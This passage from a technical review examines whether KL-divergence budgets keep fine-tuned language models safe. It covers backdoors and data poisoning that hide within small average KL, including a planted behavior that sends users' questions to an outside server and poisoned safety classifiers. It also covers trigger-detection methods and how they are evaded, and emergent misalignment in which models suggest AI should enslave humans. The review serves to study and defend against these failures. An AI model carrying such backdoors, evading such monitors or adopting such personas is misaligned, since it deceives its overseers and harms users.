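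The guarantee on how often it asks is much weaker. The theorem limits the sum, over all time, of the cube of the probability of asking. If all the models in the travel example started with equal weight, that limit is about $2 \times 10^{50}$, which is far too large to constrain a run of 32,768 steps. The sum can also stay finite even if the questions never stop. For example, this happens when the probability of asking falls as $1/\sqrt{t}$, which gives about 2,000 questions in the first million steps.

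In language models, even slight disagreement at each token adds up quickly over a long response. Suppose the minimum probabilities sum to 0.99 at each token. The imitator then has about a one in 500 million chance of finishing a 2,000-token response without asking for help. A policy that never asks is therefore at least 20 nats from this imitator, even if it does nothing unusual. Asking about whole actions instead of tokens would help, but someone would have to define the actions.

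Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) face the same difficulty with a related method in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*. They combine several models, prefer outputs that have a fair probability even under the models least likely to produce them, and abstain if they can't find one within a set number of tries. In a small test with three image sources, one of which hid a credit card number in its pictures, the method never returned a picture with a hidden number over 30 prompts, and with four tries it never abstained. But they warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little on long texts, which would make the method abstain almost all the time.

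Nobody has trained a language model against a pessimistic imitator, because there is no known practical way to approximate one. A collection of separately trained models is an obvious substitute, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse it where catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the collection covers every relevant possibility. The guarantee also fails if the true demonstrator isn't among the models considered, and no program will match a real person exactly.

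The approach also limits what an agent can achieve. People can recognize a cure for malaria without being able to find one, so it may make sense to reward an agent for finding one even when none of its steps look like anything people would do. An agent tied to what people might do will miss some of those solutions. Cohen and colleagues accept this and aim for decently superhuman performance that isn't catastrophic.

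No direct rebuttal or larger replication seems to have appeared since the conference version (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) came out in July 2025. The main follow-up, *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), drops the KL budget and describes an agent whose real rewards always lie between 0 and 1 but which believes a large negative reward is possible. After long experience of normal rewards, the agent has little to gain from a novel scheme and a lot to lose. A trusted mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected value falls too low. The mentor also takes over at random times, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from the mentor.

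Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually performs at least about as well as its best mentor. They also prove that its reward-maximizing part never triggers a sufficiently simple new event before a mentor does. In Theorem 1, a reward maximizer can stop acting like the imitator when a simple new event occurs, whereas here novelty makes the agent cautious.

Methods in this line of work often need a mentor. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) proves that a learner can avoid irreversible mistakes while asking a mentor for help less and less often, if it can transfer what it learns between similar situations. The Golden Handcuffs agent needs mentors who are safe in every situation where they might take over. Like the imitator in Theorem 1, it also relies on an idealized predictor that no computer can run.

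## Behavior on prompts the budget rarely or never measures

A 10-nat KL cap limits a policy's behavior on a prompt only if its KL on that prompt is at most 10 nats. Developers usually cap or penalize the average KL over many prompts, which can stay small even when behavior on a few of them changes completely.

### Rare prompts and the average

Let $f$ be the fraction of prompts that contain a trigger, a feature such as a code word or a date on which the model's behavior switches. If the KL is $k$ nats on those prompts and $k_0$ on all the others, the average is

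$$f\,k + (1-f)\,k_0$$

A policy that matches the reference on all prompts without the trigger has $k_0 = 0$, so the average is $f\,k$. For example, 100 nats on one prompt in 100,000 adds only 0.001 nats to the average, but is enough to make the model recite an arbitrary string of 43 digits whenever the trigger appears. At the same trigger frequency, an average budget of 1 nat allows 100,000 nats on each triggered prompt.

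The earlier bounds still hold, but only for rates averaged over all prompts. By Pinsker's inequality, a budget of 0.001 nats limits the change in any behavior's overall rate to 2.2 percentage points. If a behavior never happened before and now always follows this trigger, its overall rate rises by 0.001 percentage points.

A test on 1,000 random prompts has a 1% chance of including a triggered one, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 300,000 prompts. But if the test does include one, its KL of 100 nats will be an obvious outlier, so developers should log the largest KL on any single prompt as well as the mean.

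A KL penalty works better here than a cap on the average. The fraction $f$ multiplies both the reward and the KL of triggered prompts, so it cancels out of the trade-off between them. At the optimum, the 1/β limit for rewards between 0 and 1 therefore applies to each training prompt separately, however rare it is. If the triggered behavior earns no extra reward, the optimum doesn't make it more likely. But real training may be far from the optimum on a prompt that appears ten times in a million. Also, most of the experiments below used plain supervised fine-tuning to install triggered behavior, which has no KL penalty.

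### Contexts missing from training

If a context never occurs in training, $f$ is zero and the budget doesn't limit the KL in that context. A large enough sample of training prompts will eventually include a rare trigger, but not a context that is absent from training. The penalty doesn't act on an absent context either, so the model's behavior there depends on how its training generalizes.

In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) trained VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, to refuse harmful requests. Every training request came with a safety prompt telling the model to assess the request and refuse if it was harmful. They then tested the model without that prompt, since people who download an open model may not use one. One run used GRPO with a KL penalty of 0.04, which the software computed with the safety prompt present.

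The logged KL in that run stayed below about 0.0019 nats per token. Latif and colleagues explain that a KL bound limits the change in the rate of unsafe responses only in the context where the bound holds. A policy could match the reference exactly whenever the safety prompt is present, giving a training KL of zero, and still comply with every harmful request when the prompt is absent.

The bound would be weak even with the safety prompt present. Responses averaged around 770 tokens, so 0.0019 nats per token comes to about 1.5 nats per response. At that KL, Pinsker's inequality allows the unsafe rate to change by up to about 85 percentage points. The logged figure is also a biased estimate of the KL, because the software sampled responses with settings that favor likely tokens but computed the log ratios without those settings.

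The KL-penalized run did no measurable harm to safety. Without the safety prompt, 15.2% of its responses to harmful requests were unsafe, compared with 15.4% before training, a difference well within the noise. The experiment therefore shows only that a safety guarantee is missing. The model solved fewer problems on a maths test, 176 out of 200 instead of 186, largely because it left more of them without a final answer, but the drop could be due to chance (p = 0.052).

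### Directions in weight space that add little KL

Training changes a model's weights, and the output probabilities change as a result. Latif and colleagues use a standard approximation to show which weight changes a KL penalty discourages. If $u$ is a small change in the weights, the average KL on the training prompts is roughly

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,u^{\top} F\,u$$

KL has no term proportional to $u$ because its minimum, zero, is at the starting weights. The matrix $F$ is the Fisher information, and $u^{\top}Fu$ is the average squared rate at which the log probabilities of the reference's outputs change as the weights move along $u$. That average covers only the training prompts, in the training context. If moving along $u$ hardly changes the outputs there, the weights can move a long way with little increase in KL, however much outputs change on other prompts or in other contexts.

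Suppose a model refuses half the time. One weight shifts its log-odds of refusing on every prompt, and a second weight shifts them only on triggered prompts, which make up one in 100,000 prompts. The second weight's entry in $F$ is 100,000 times smaller, so it can move about 316 times as far for the same KL. With an average budget of 0.001 nats, changing the first weight can raise the refusal rate from 50% to about 52%. Changing the second can eliminate refusals on triggered prompts, which adds 0.69 nats on those prompts and 0.000007 on average. If the trigger never occurs in training, the second weight's entry in $F$ is zero.

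An alternative is to pull all the weights equally toward their starting values, which doesn't depend on the choice of prompts. Latif and colleagues tried this in another run with a training method that makes random changes to the weights. The unsafe rate without the safety prompt fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, compared with 13.8% for the same method with no pull. This is promising, but each figure comes from a single training run.

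Keeping the weights close doesn't guarantee similar behavior either, because a small change to some weights might change behavior a lot. A guarantee would require a limit on how fast behavior changes as the weights move, and Latif and colleagues didn't estimate that rate.

### How few examples it takes

Security researchers use "backdoor" for a triggered behavior that somebody has planted, and "data poisoning" for planting one through the training data. The arithmetic shows that a backdoor can fit within a tiny average KL. Training can also produce backdoors in practice.

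The largest experiment is by Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. It didn't work with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size, even though the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

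They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The backdoor's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. This is a problem for average KL. If KL is averaged over prompts from the training data, 100 times as much clean data makes the triggered prompts' contribution to the average about 100 times smaller, while the behavior stays about as strong.

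A similar result holds for the classifiers that AI companies use to screen requests. In *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, an Anthropic study, Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 8B to flag requests related to biological weapons and other biological harms, using training sets of about 8,000, 16,500 and 33,000 examples. At all three sizes, about 32 poisoned examples were enough to make the classifier pass nearly any harmful request that contained the trigger. An internal Anthropic classifier passed 67 of 100 such requests when trained with 32 poisoned examples and all 100 when trained with 128, though each result comes from a single run.

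The backdoors sometimes made the classifiers easier to fool in other ways, which could reveal that a backdoor was there. But in some versions of the experiment, this side effect was so small that Bowers and colleagues thought testers would probably miss it.

Ordinary reinforcement learning can also strengthen an existing backdoor. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Lai, Carlini and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 started with a planted tendency to send users' questions to an outside server, which they did in at most 0.2% of responses. The server gave good answers, so using it earned more reward, and training on clean data raised the rate to 40–98% on training prompts and 13–30% on new ones. When the planted behavior was initially weaker, the same training didn't amplify it.

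The event bound implies that raising the rate from 0.2% to 98% takes a KL divergence of at least 6 nats per response. A penalty coefficient of 0.05 can allow 20 nats, so a KL penalty of ordinary strength wouldn't necessarily have prevented this increase.

Lai and colleagues also tested a version of the behavior that depended on a trigger. On new prompts with the trigger, the rate of the behavior rose from about 1% to 30% for Qwen and from near zero to 73% for Haiku. Without the trigger, it was zero for Qwen and about 7% for Haiku. They argue that random sampling wouldn't reliably expose a backdoor like this. That seems right for Qwen, but about one in 14 of Haiku's responses without the trigger would show the behavior. The trigger occurred in the reinforcement learning prompts, so logging KL for each prompt might have revealed the change.

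### Triggers that nobody chose

Triggers can also arise by accident. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated topics, which is called emergent misalignment. One suggested remedy is to mix in plenty of harmless data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that this can hide the problem instead of removing it.

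In one experiment, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were fine-tuned on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat, then asked questions unrelated to code. With no special prompt, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But when the prompt asked for answers in a format resembling the code data, the rates were 22.3% and 31.2%, even with only 20% insecure code.

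In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was recipes for fish dishes with poisonous ingredients, and the rest was safe recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip. The insecure-code models could still misbehave when a prompt contained code-related cues, even after further training on 10,000 examples of good behavior.

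It's hard to predict which prompts will accidentally trigger a behavior. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) studied models trained with a prompt that explicitly asked for the bad behavior, a technique meant to keep the behavior from appearing without that prompt. Other prompts could still bring it back, and the strongest triggers produced internal activations close to those of the training prompt. Similarity between activations predicted this better than similarity between texts. So a developer who picks extra test prompts because they look like the training data may miss some that trigger the behavior.

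### Which studies measured KL

Most of this evidence comes from measurements of behavior and performance rather than KL. Souly and colleagues checked that their fine-tuned models behaved normally without the trigger, or with a similar but wrong phrase, and that benchmark scores held up. Bowers and colleagues measured how easily attackers could fool their classifiers at fixed or similar false-alarm rates. Lai and colleagues measured how often the models contacted the server and how accurate their answers were, and Dubiński and colleagues measured misaligned answers and truthfulness. A model can pass all of these checks and still have a large KL from its reference, for instance because its style has changed. These studies therefore show that a backdoor can coexist with normal performance, but not that it fits within a small KL budget.

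In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) edited a tiny fraction of the weights of Phi-2, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, so that the model produced a fixed output in response to a trigger. On eight ordinary prompts, Tanveer measured an average KL from the clean model of 0.000015 nats per token, or 0.03 nats over 2,000 tokens. The two models had the same most likely next token at every position. For comparison, two copies of GPT-2 that differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning had a KL of 0.057 nats per token, nearly 4,000 times as much.

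The Phi-2 measurement averages over the clean model's probabilities, so it is the reverse of the KL that fine-tuning normally penalizes. It also covers only the prompt text, not the model's responses. Backdooring doesn't always leave the KL low. A backdoored GPT-2, a much smaller model, had a KL of 0.93 nats per token from its clean version, so the same check would have caught it easily.

### Capping the KL on the worst prompt

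Limiting the largest KL on any prompt, instead of the average, would fix this if we could compute that maximum. Tanveer reports both the mean and the maximum over the eight test prompts, but notes that the maximum isn't a bound for other inputs.

Testing more prompts helps only with triggers that aren't too rare. If a model behaves normally on a million random prompts, we can be 95% confident that it would behave unusually on fewer than about three in a million. Someone who plants a backdoor can easily choose a rarer trigger than that. With a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, there are about 6 × 10^18 possible four-token phrases, and testing them all at a million per second would take about 185,000 years.

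Searching for triggers with gradients avoids having to try every phrase, but so far it hasn't worked very well. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites a public competition in which such methods achieved a recall of about 0.16, roughly what random sentences would achieve. Even a good search could only give a lower bound on the maximum over prompts, because it couldn't rule out a worse prompt.

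A search can sometimes set off the behavior without finding the exact trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reported that parts of a trigger often worked, and in one very small model a single token worked about half the time. But this varied between models, and in the models Souly and colleagues fine-tuned, phrases that only resembled the trigger mostly had no effect.

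Nobody can measure the maximum, but software could enforce one while the model is running. Running the reference model alongside makes it easy to compute the exact KL for each next token, so the software could add up the KL during a response and switch to the reference once the budget runs out. Cohen and colleagues' teacher agent worked on a similar principle. This would cover every prompt, including ones nobody thought to test, but it would roughly double the computation if the two models are the same size. It would still permit any behavior that fits within the budget and any backdoor already in the reference.

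### Looking for hidden behavior directly

Since KL on ordinary prompts contains so little information about triggers, several groups have tried other ways to find them.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) compare a suspect model's internal activations with those of a clean public model. They first train the clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. None of these prompts trigger the hidden behavior, so the clean model doesn't learn it, and the two models' activations should differ most on prompts that do.

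In all eight backdoored models tested, the difference on triggered prompts was between 7 and 205 standard deviations above normal. An auditor wouldn't have those prompts, so it matters more that related prompts also stood out. For example, one model's trigger was a user who sounded obsessed with Harry Potter, and ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored 6 standard deviations above normal. The signal was weaker for political censorship in two Chinese models, and for one of them it was below the usual cutoff.

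Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to evade their own method by training a backdoored model to keep its activations close to a clean model's. The backdoor then worked on only 13% to 48% of triggered prompts, down from 100%. This is encouraging, but they tried this evasion with just one backdoor. Their method gives an auditor few clues about an arbitrary password, because no ordinary prompts are similar to it. They tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and they warn that a clean result doesn't prove there is no backdoor.

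Poisoned models tend to memorize their poisoned examples, and Bullwinkel and colleagues use this to search for triggers. Their method collects text the model has memorized, looks for recurring phrases, and tests whether adding each phrase to ordinary prompts changes the model's outputs and attention patterns in a suspicious way. Part of the test uses a measure closely related to KL, but it compares the model with itself, with and without the phrase, so it doesn't need a clean reference model.

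This method detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed output and 5 of 6 models with a backdoor that produced insecure code, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. It works less well if the model hasn't memorized the poisoned data, and Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorization in a backdoored model of their own. It mostly doesn't cover triggers that depend on context instead of a fixed phrase, and an attacker who knew about it could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger.

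**Reading the weights.** A change that adds no KL on ordinary prompts still alters the weights. Khilar compares a suspect model's weight changes with those of a few clean fine-tunes of the same base model, and looks for tokens on which the suspect's changes act unusually strongly. In 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. But when Khilar trained the backdoored models to evade this test, the test failed every time, and the backdoors still worked perfectly. The models were also small and the task was artificial.

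Tanveer's scanner combines evidence from weights, activations and outputs. It labeled four of five backdoored models correctly, but gave the fifth the same "suspicious" label as all 17 clean models, so it can't certify that a model is clean.

There may be no general way to detect hidden backdoors. Khilar describes proofs that, for some kinds of neural network, someone who constructs the weights directly can hide a backdoor that no efficient test will find, even with full access to the weights. One of these proofs holds even against auditors with unlimited computing power. It is still an open question whether backdoors installed by fine-tuning on poisoned data can be hidden this well, and one theorist argues that anything a model can learn that way can also be recovered from its weights. Across the formal results Khilar reviews, detection gets harder the less often the model deviates from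 normal behavior.

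## Persona shifts in models fine-tuned under a KL penalty

A KL budget can fail to prevent a backdoor because the trigger rarely appears in the prompts the budget covers. Emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behavior from one narrow subject to unrelated ones, needs no rare trigger, so it is a good test of whether a KL penalty can stop fine-tuning from installing a disposition that never appears directly in the training data. Several groups have run this test.

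### The original finding and its extensions

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by training GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks to write code with security holes. According to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Nature Asia's press release about their *Nature* article, the trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. About a fifth of its answers to a set of unrelated questions were misaligned, whereas none of the original model's were. When asked about philosophy, the trained model suggested that AI should enslave humans.

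Most later studies reuse Betley's test, which consists of a few open-ended questions, such as what the model would do if it ruled the world. Another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

Training a model on wrong answers to ordinary questions can cause broad misalignment, as training on insecure code does. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained GPT-4o on wrong answers to them. All eight subjects produced broad misalignment, and subtly wrong answers produced slightly more of it than absurdly wrong ones. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested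 robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. A version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training became about as misaligned as the ordinary one, so losing safety training can't be the whole explanation.

Broad misalignment also emerged in reinforcement learning, when a grader rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers. A reward carries much less information than a written example, so Wang and colleagues infer that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. Some of the trained models mentioned a persona in their reasoning, such as "AntiGPT" or "bad boy."

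### Directions that carry the change

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to see what had changed inside GPT-4o. This tool splits a model's internal activations into many features, each corresponding to a direction in activation space. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after training on bad data, then tested each by adding it to the original model's activations while the model answered questions.

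Ten features had the strongest effect. Adding one of them made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it made misaligned models behave better. The most effective feature, called "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model examined.

Chen and colleagues introduced a simpler version of the same idea, called a persona vector. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. A model answers the same questions under an "evil" system prompt and a "helpful" one, and the persona vector is the difference between its average activations in the two cases.

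*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) repeated the feature analysis on four open-weight models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on bad medical, legal or security advice gave misalignment rates of 17% to 35%. In Gemma 3 27B without any fine-tuning, adding one feature that normally responds to attempts to turn the assistant "evil" raised the rate to 62%.

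Only about a fifth of the candidate features that Vetter and colleagues picked by hand caused any misalignment, though randomly chosen features almost never did. The features that caused the most misalignment in an aligned model weren't always the ones whose removal realigned a misaligned model.

### What a persona shift would look like

According to the persona hypothesis, the reference model already contains a malicious character with a small weight *w*, and fine-tuning on bad data raises that weight. If this is right, the shift needs little KL, at most ln(1/*w*). Before fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter model that Kaczér and colleagues tested gave misaligned answers to general questions 0.08% of the time. If one persona produced all of those answers, adopting it completely would take at most about 7.1 nats per answer.

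The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from preventive steering, a training method that adds the evil persona vector to the model's activations during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the evil trait, strengthening the trait in the weights does less to reduce the training loss. When the 7-billion-parameter model was fine-tuned on bad medical advice, preventive steering cut its misalignment rate from 19.8% to 0.2%.

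If fine-tuning only raised the weight of one persona, all of that persona's bad behaviors should become more common in fixed proportions. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight kinds of bad behavior in 104 fine-tuned models, scoring each change from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible rate). But among pairs of models with identical rates on Betley's questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior.

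Some of those pairs have different base models, which might contain different personas. The training data also matters. Domingues and colleagues cite an earlier observation by Wang and colleagues that models trained on insecure code mostly sought control and violated privacy, while models trained on wrong advice made harmful recommendations. A mixture of several personas could explain this, but the hypothesis becomes hard to test if we add a new persona for every new pattern of behavior.

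Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated their misalignment features, and found stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Fine-tuning on these documents didn't reliably make models misaligned, even though text about villains should also raise the weight of a villain persona. Fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had generated from the same content did reliably make them misaligned. Something about the question-and-answer format or the machine-written wording therefore matters. The wording is a plausible cause, since models can pass traits to each other through text that seems unrelated to those traits.

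*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that supports the format explanation. Fine-tuning models on the most downvoted human-written answers to chemistry questions from Stack Exchange sites caused broad misalignment, but the most upvoted answers caused some too. The effect of the upvoted answers looks more like forgetting, the main rival explanation, in which further training of any kind weakens the effects of earlier alignment training.

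Zhang and colleagues compared misaligned models with the pretrained models they came from, question by question, and found an average correlation of only about 0.3 between their harmlessness scores. This is too weak to support the explanation that the misaligned models simply forgot their later training and returned to their pretrained behavior. It also gives little support to the idea that they adopted a persona the pretrained models would show on the same questions.

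### A KL penalty on harmful training data

Kaczér and colleagues ran the most direct test of a KL penalty. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, two open-weight models, on four harmful datasets: Betley's insecure code, and subtly bad legal, medical and security advice. Each run made a single pass through 5,400 examples and trained only a small set of added weights. The loss was

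$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{data}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}$$

where the first term is the usual loss for imitating the data and λ is a penalty coefficient, like β. The software computed the KL from the original model on the harmful training examples themselves. The penalty therefore covered text from the dataset, not text written by the trained model, and none of the general questions used for testing.

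For their main results they chose λ = 0.1. They measured broad misalignment on 24 prompts (eight general questions in three formats each) and narrow misalignment on held-out questions from the training subject. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the broad and narrow rates were:

| Training data | No defense | KL penalty | 5% selected harmless data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% / 51.6% | 0.4% / 25.7% | 0.3% / 52.8% |
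| Legal advice | 25.3% / 22.7% | 2.2% / 8.7% | 0.8% / 21.7% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% / 51.7% | 1.6% / 35.8% | 1.5% / 52.4% |
| Security advice | 26.3% / 16.8% | 2.0% / 6.6% | 1.3% / 18.2% |

The KL penalty reduced broad misalignment by 90% to 92% on every dataset. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the reduction was 86% to 100%. On security advice, for example, that model's broad misalignment fell from 40.8% to 2.9%. A data-mixing method, shown in the last column of the table, reduced broad misalignment slightly more and did not reduce narrow misalignment.

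Narrow misalignment here stands for whatever a customer wants a model to learn. The KL penalty reduced narrow misalignment by between a third and two thirds in the smaller model. The scores for it are rough, because the judge marked 32% of the undefended model's legal answers and 44% of its security answers as incoherent. That may be why the undefended model scored as less misaligned on those two subjects than on general questions.

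The penalty reduced the share of the smaller model's answers to general questions that were incoherent from 11%–23% to 0.5%–2.3%. This makes the drop in misalignment more convincing, since an incoherent answer can't count as misaligned. The penalized model gave far fewer misaligned answers even though more of its answers were coherent enough to count.

Kaczér and colleagues also varied the penalty. On medical advice, the results were:

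| λ | Broad misalignment | Narrow misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| 0.01 | 15.4% | 53.4% |
| 0.03 | 10.3% | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 6.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0.8% |

As the KL penalty increases, broad misalignment disappears before narrow misalignment does. At λ = 0.03, the penalty nearly halved the rate of broad misalignment in the model trained on bad medical advice, but the model still learned to give that advice. The same setting cut the broad rate from 4.0% to 0.5% for insecure code, but only from 25.3% to 18.4% for legal advice. So no single value of λ works well for every dataset, and a developer who doesn't know what is wrong with the data can't tune λ for it.

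A KL penalty on medical answers can change what a model says about ruling the world if fine-tuning installs a persona with the same weight on every prompt. Such a persona also alters the model's predictions on the medical training text, so the penalty applies to it there. A backdoor doesn't alter predictions on text that lacks its trigger. Kaczér and colleagues cite a related explanation from Soligo and colleagues, who found that making a model generally misaligned takes a smaller change to its weights than making it misaligned on only one subject. Soligo and colleagues also tested a KL penalty, which suppressed the broad change, but misalignment spread again after a little more training without the penalty.

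### What the penalty does to useful learning

Kaczér and colleagues invented an arithmetic task, OpSwap, to test whether the penalty also blocks harmless learning. The task changes what the operators mean. In one version, plus means times and times means plus, so 4 + 2 is 8. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the three altered versions to 30–38%. With the KL penalty, accuracy was 0%, 1% and 0%, the same as before training. On arithmetic with the normal meanings, the penalized model scored 48% and the unpenalized model 37%.

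The penalty did not reduce accuracy on a more realistic task, answering questions about passages in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. Accuracy rose from zero to 41.6% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 44.6% with the penalty. The answers are phrases from the passage, so the reference model could probably already find many of them and only had to learn the expected form. OpSwap, by contrast, repeatedly requires numbers to which the reference model assigns low probability.

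In a reinforcement learning test on school maths, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct went from 66% to 91% accuracy without a KL penalty. With penalty coefficients of 0.1, 0.3 and 1, it reached 88%, 78% and 61%. Preventive steering had worked well against misalignment, but here the stronger of two settings reduced accuracy to 38%.

The total failure on OpSwap is odd, because a KL coefficient of 0.1 is small. Suppose the reference model gives the correct token a probability of one in 1,000, and the training data always contains that token. If the loss and the KL are both per-token averages, the penalized loss is lowest when the trained model gives the token a probability above 90%, for either direction of the KL. The same reasoning applies to a persona with a starting weight of one in 1,000. Adopting it adds at most 0.69 to the penalty for each answer, but can lower the loss by up to 6.9 by predicting the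 harmful data better.

At the optimum, a true coefficient of 0.1 should have allowed both the new arithmetic and the persona. Either the penalty was stronger than its coefficient suggests, for instance because the code summed KL over tokens but averaged the loss, or training was still far from the optimum after one pass through the data. If training stopped too early, the persona might appear with more training under the same penalty.

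Results from Zhang and colleagues give another reason to suspect that the penalty works mainly by limiting learning. In most of their runs, broad misalignment increased as the loss on the training data fell. They tried several learning-rate schedules on risky financial advice, and none produced a model that learned the data equally well but was meaningfully less misaligned. Similarly, in Gao and colleagues' experiments on reward models, the KL penalty did about as well as stopping early.

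The medical results suggest that the penalty does a little more than slow learning, because at λ = 0.03 the broad rate halved while the narrow rate didn't change. But the narrow rate, about 52%, may be close to the maximum possible on this test, which could hide a real difference in learning. Comparing a penalized run with an unpenalized one stopped at the same training loss would help determine whether the penalty only slows learning.

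### Mixing in data or moving the penalty

Kaczér and colleagues recommend a data-mixing method that adds harmless examples to the harmful ones. To choose the harmless examples, they train a few misaligned models on other subjects. They then score each harmless answer by how much worse the misaligned models predict it than the aligned model does, and keep the highest-scoring answers. They also drop refusals, which had made the trained models less coherent.

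With 5% extra data, the method reduced broad misalignment by an average of 94% in the smaller model, without harming narrow learning or OpSwap. The larger model needed more extra data. After training on medical advice, its broad misalignment rate was 7.9% with 5% extra data and 0.4% with 50%. The KL penalty gave a rate of 2.5%, lower than the method's rate with 5% extra data.

Dubiński and colleagues found that data mixing can leave a model misaligned on prompts that resemble the bad data, so a low rate of misalignment on general questions may be weak evidence that the problem is gone. The KL penalty may have the same problem. At λ = 0.1, a third of answers to medical questions were still misaligned, and nobody knows which other prompts would produce misaligned answers.

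*Selective Generalization*, a LessWrong post by Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, seems at first to contradict the result on data mixing. They trained Qwen3-8B on bad medical advice and tried to keep the rest of its behavior intact using about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. Mixing these examples into the training data slightly lowered general alignment. Giving them more weight helped, but the model then learned less of the medical task. Of the seven methods tested, a KL penalty and DPO on pairs of aligned and misaligned answers gave the best trade-offs.

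The choice of examples probably explains much of the disagreement. Kaczér and colleagues added about 270 examples at the 5% setting, similar to the number Azarbal and colleagues used, but drew them from a broad collection of everyday requests. Azarbal and colleagues used a narrower set, and they too got better results with a more diverse safety dataset.

The two groups also measured KL on different prompts. Azarbal and colleagues penalized divergence only on the harmless examples, so the penalty didn't directly oppose learning the medical task. Kaczér and colleagues did so on the harmful examples, where learning the task adds to the penalty. This difference could also explain why longer training improved the trade-off for Azarbal and colleagues. Nothing in the medical data directly rewards changing the answers to harmless prompts, so a model can reach the optimum with hardly any KL on them.

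A commenter on the post was surprised that the KL penalty beat mixing in example answers by so much, since training on answers written by the reference model would also pull the model toward the reference. The difference may come from who wrote the answers. Answers from another source also pull the model toward that source's style. Each answer also shows only one of the many responses the reference might have given, whereas a KL penalty compares the full set of probabilities at every token.

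Moving the penalty to harmless prompts may not protect the model far beyond those prompts. In a second experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained Gemma-2b-it, a small model, to find greatest common divisors. Every answer that users proposed in the training data was correct, so the data contained only examples of agreement. The model became better at maths but also started to confirm wrong answers, even about capital cities and medicine. Only examples of correcting people about common divisors protected the model on questions about common divisors, while examples about capital cities didn't.

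In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) restrict the persona's features instead of the output probabilities. They identified 20 features that control misalignment in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then penalized fine-tuning only when it moved one of them toward misalignment. Across six subjects, this reduced broad misalignment by 93% and the intended narrow learning by about 4%. It gave a consistently better trade-off than a KL penalty, which also resists changes unrelated to the persona.

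However, when they trained for more than one pass through the data, misalignment gradually returned, even with a strong penalty. The 20 features were still blocked, but a new search found other features in the same layer that could produce the behavior. Blocking those as well kept misalignment lower. This is evidence against the idea that a few directions carry the whole change. It also shows an advantage of a KL penalty, which applies to any change in the outputs on the prompts it covers, whichever features cause it.

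### Disputes over measurement

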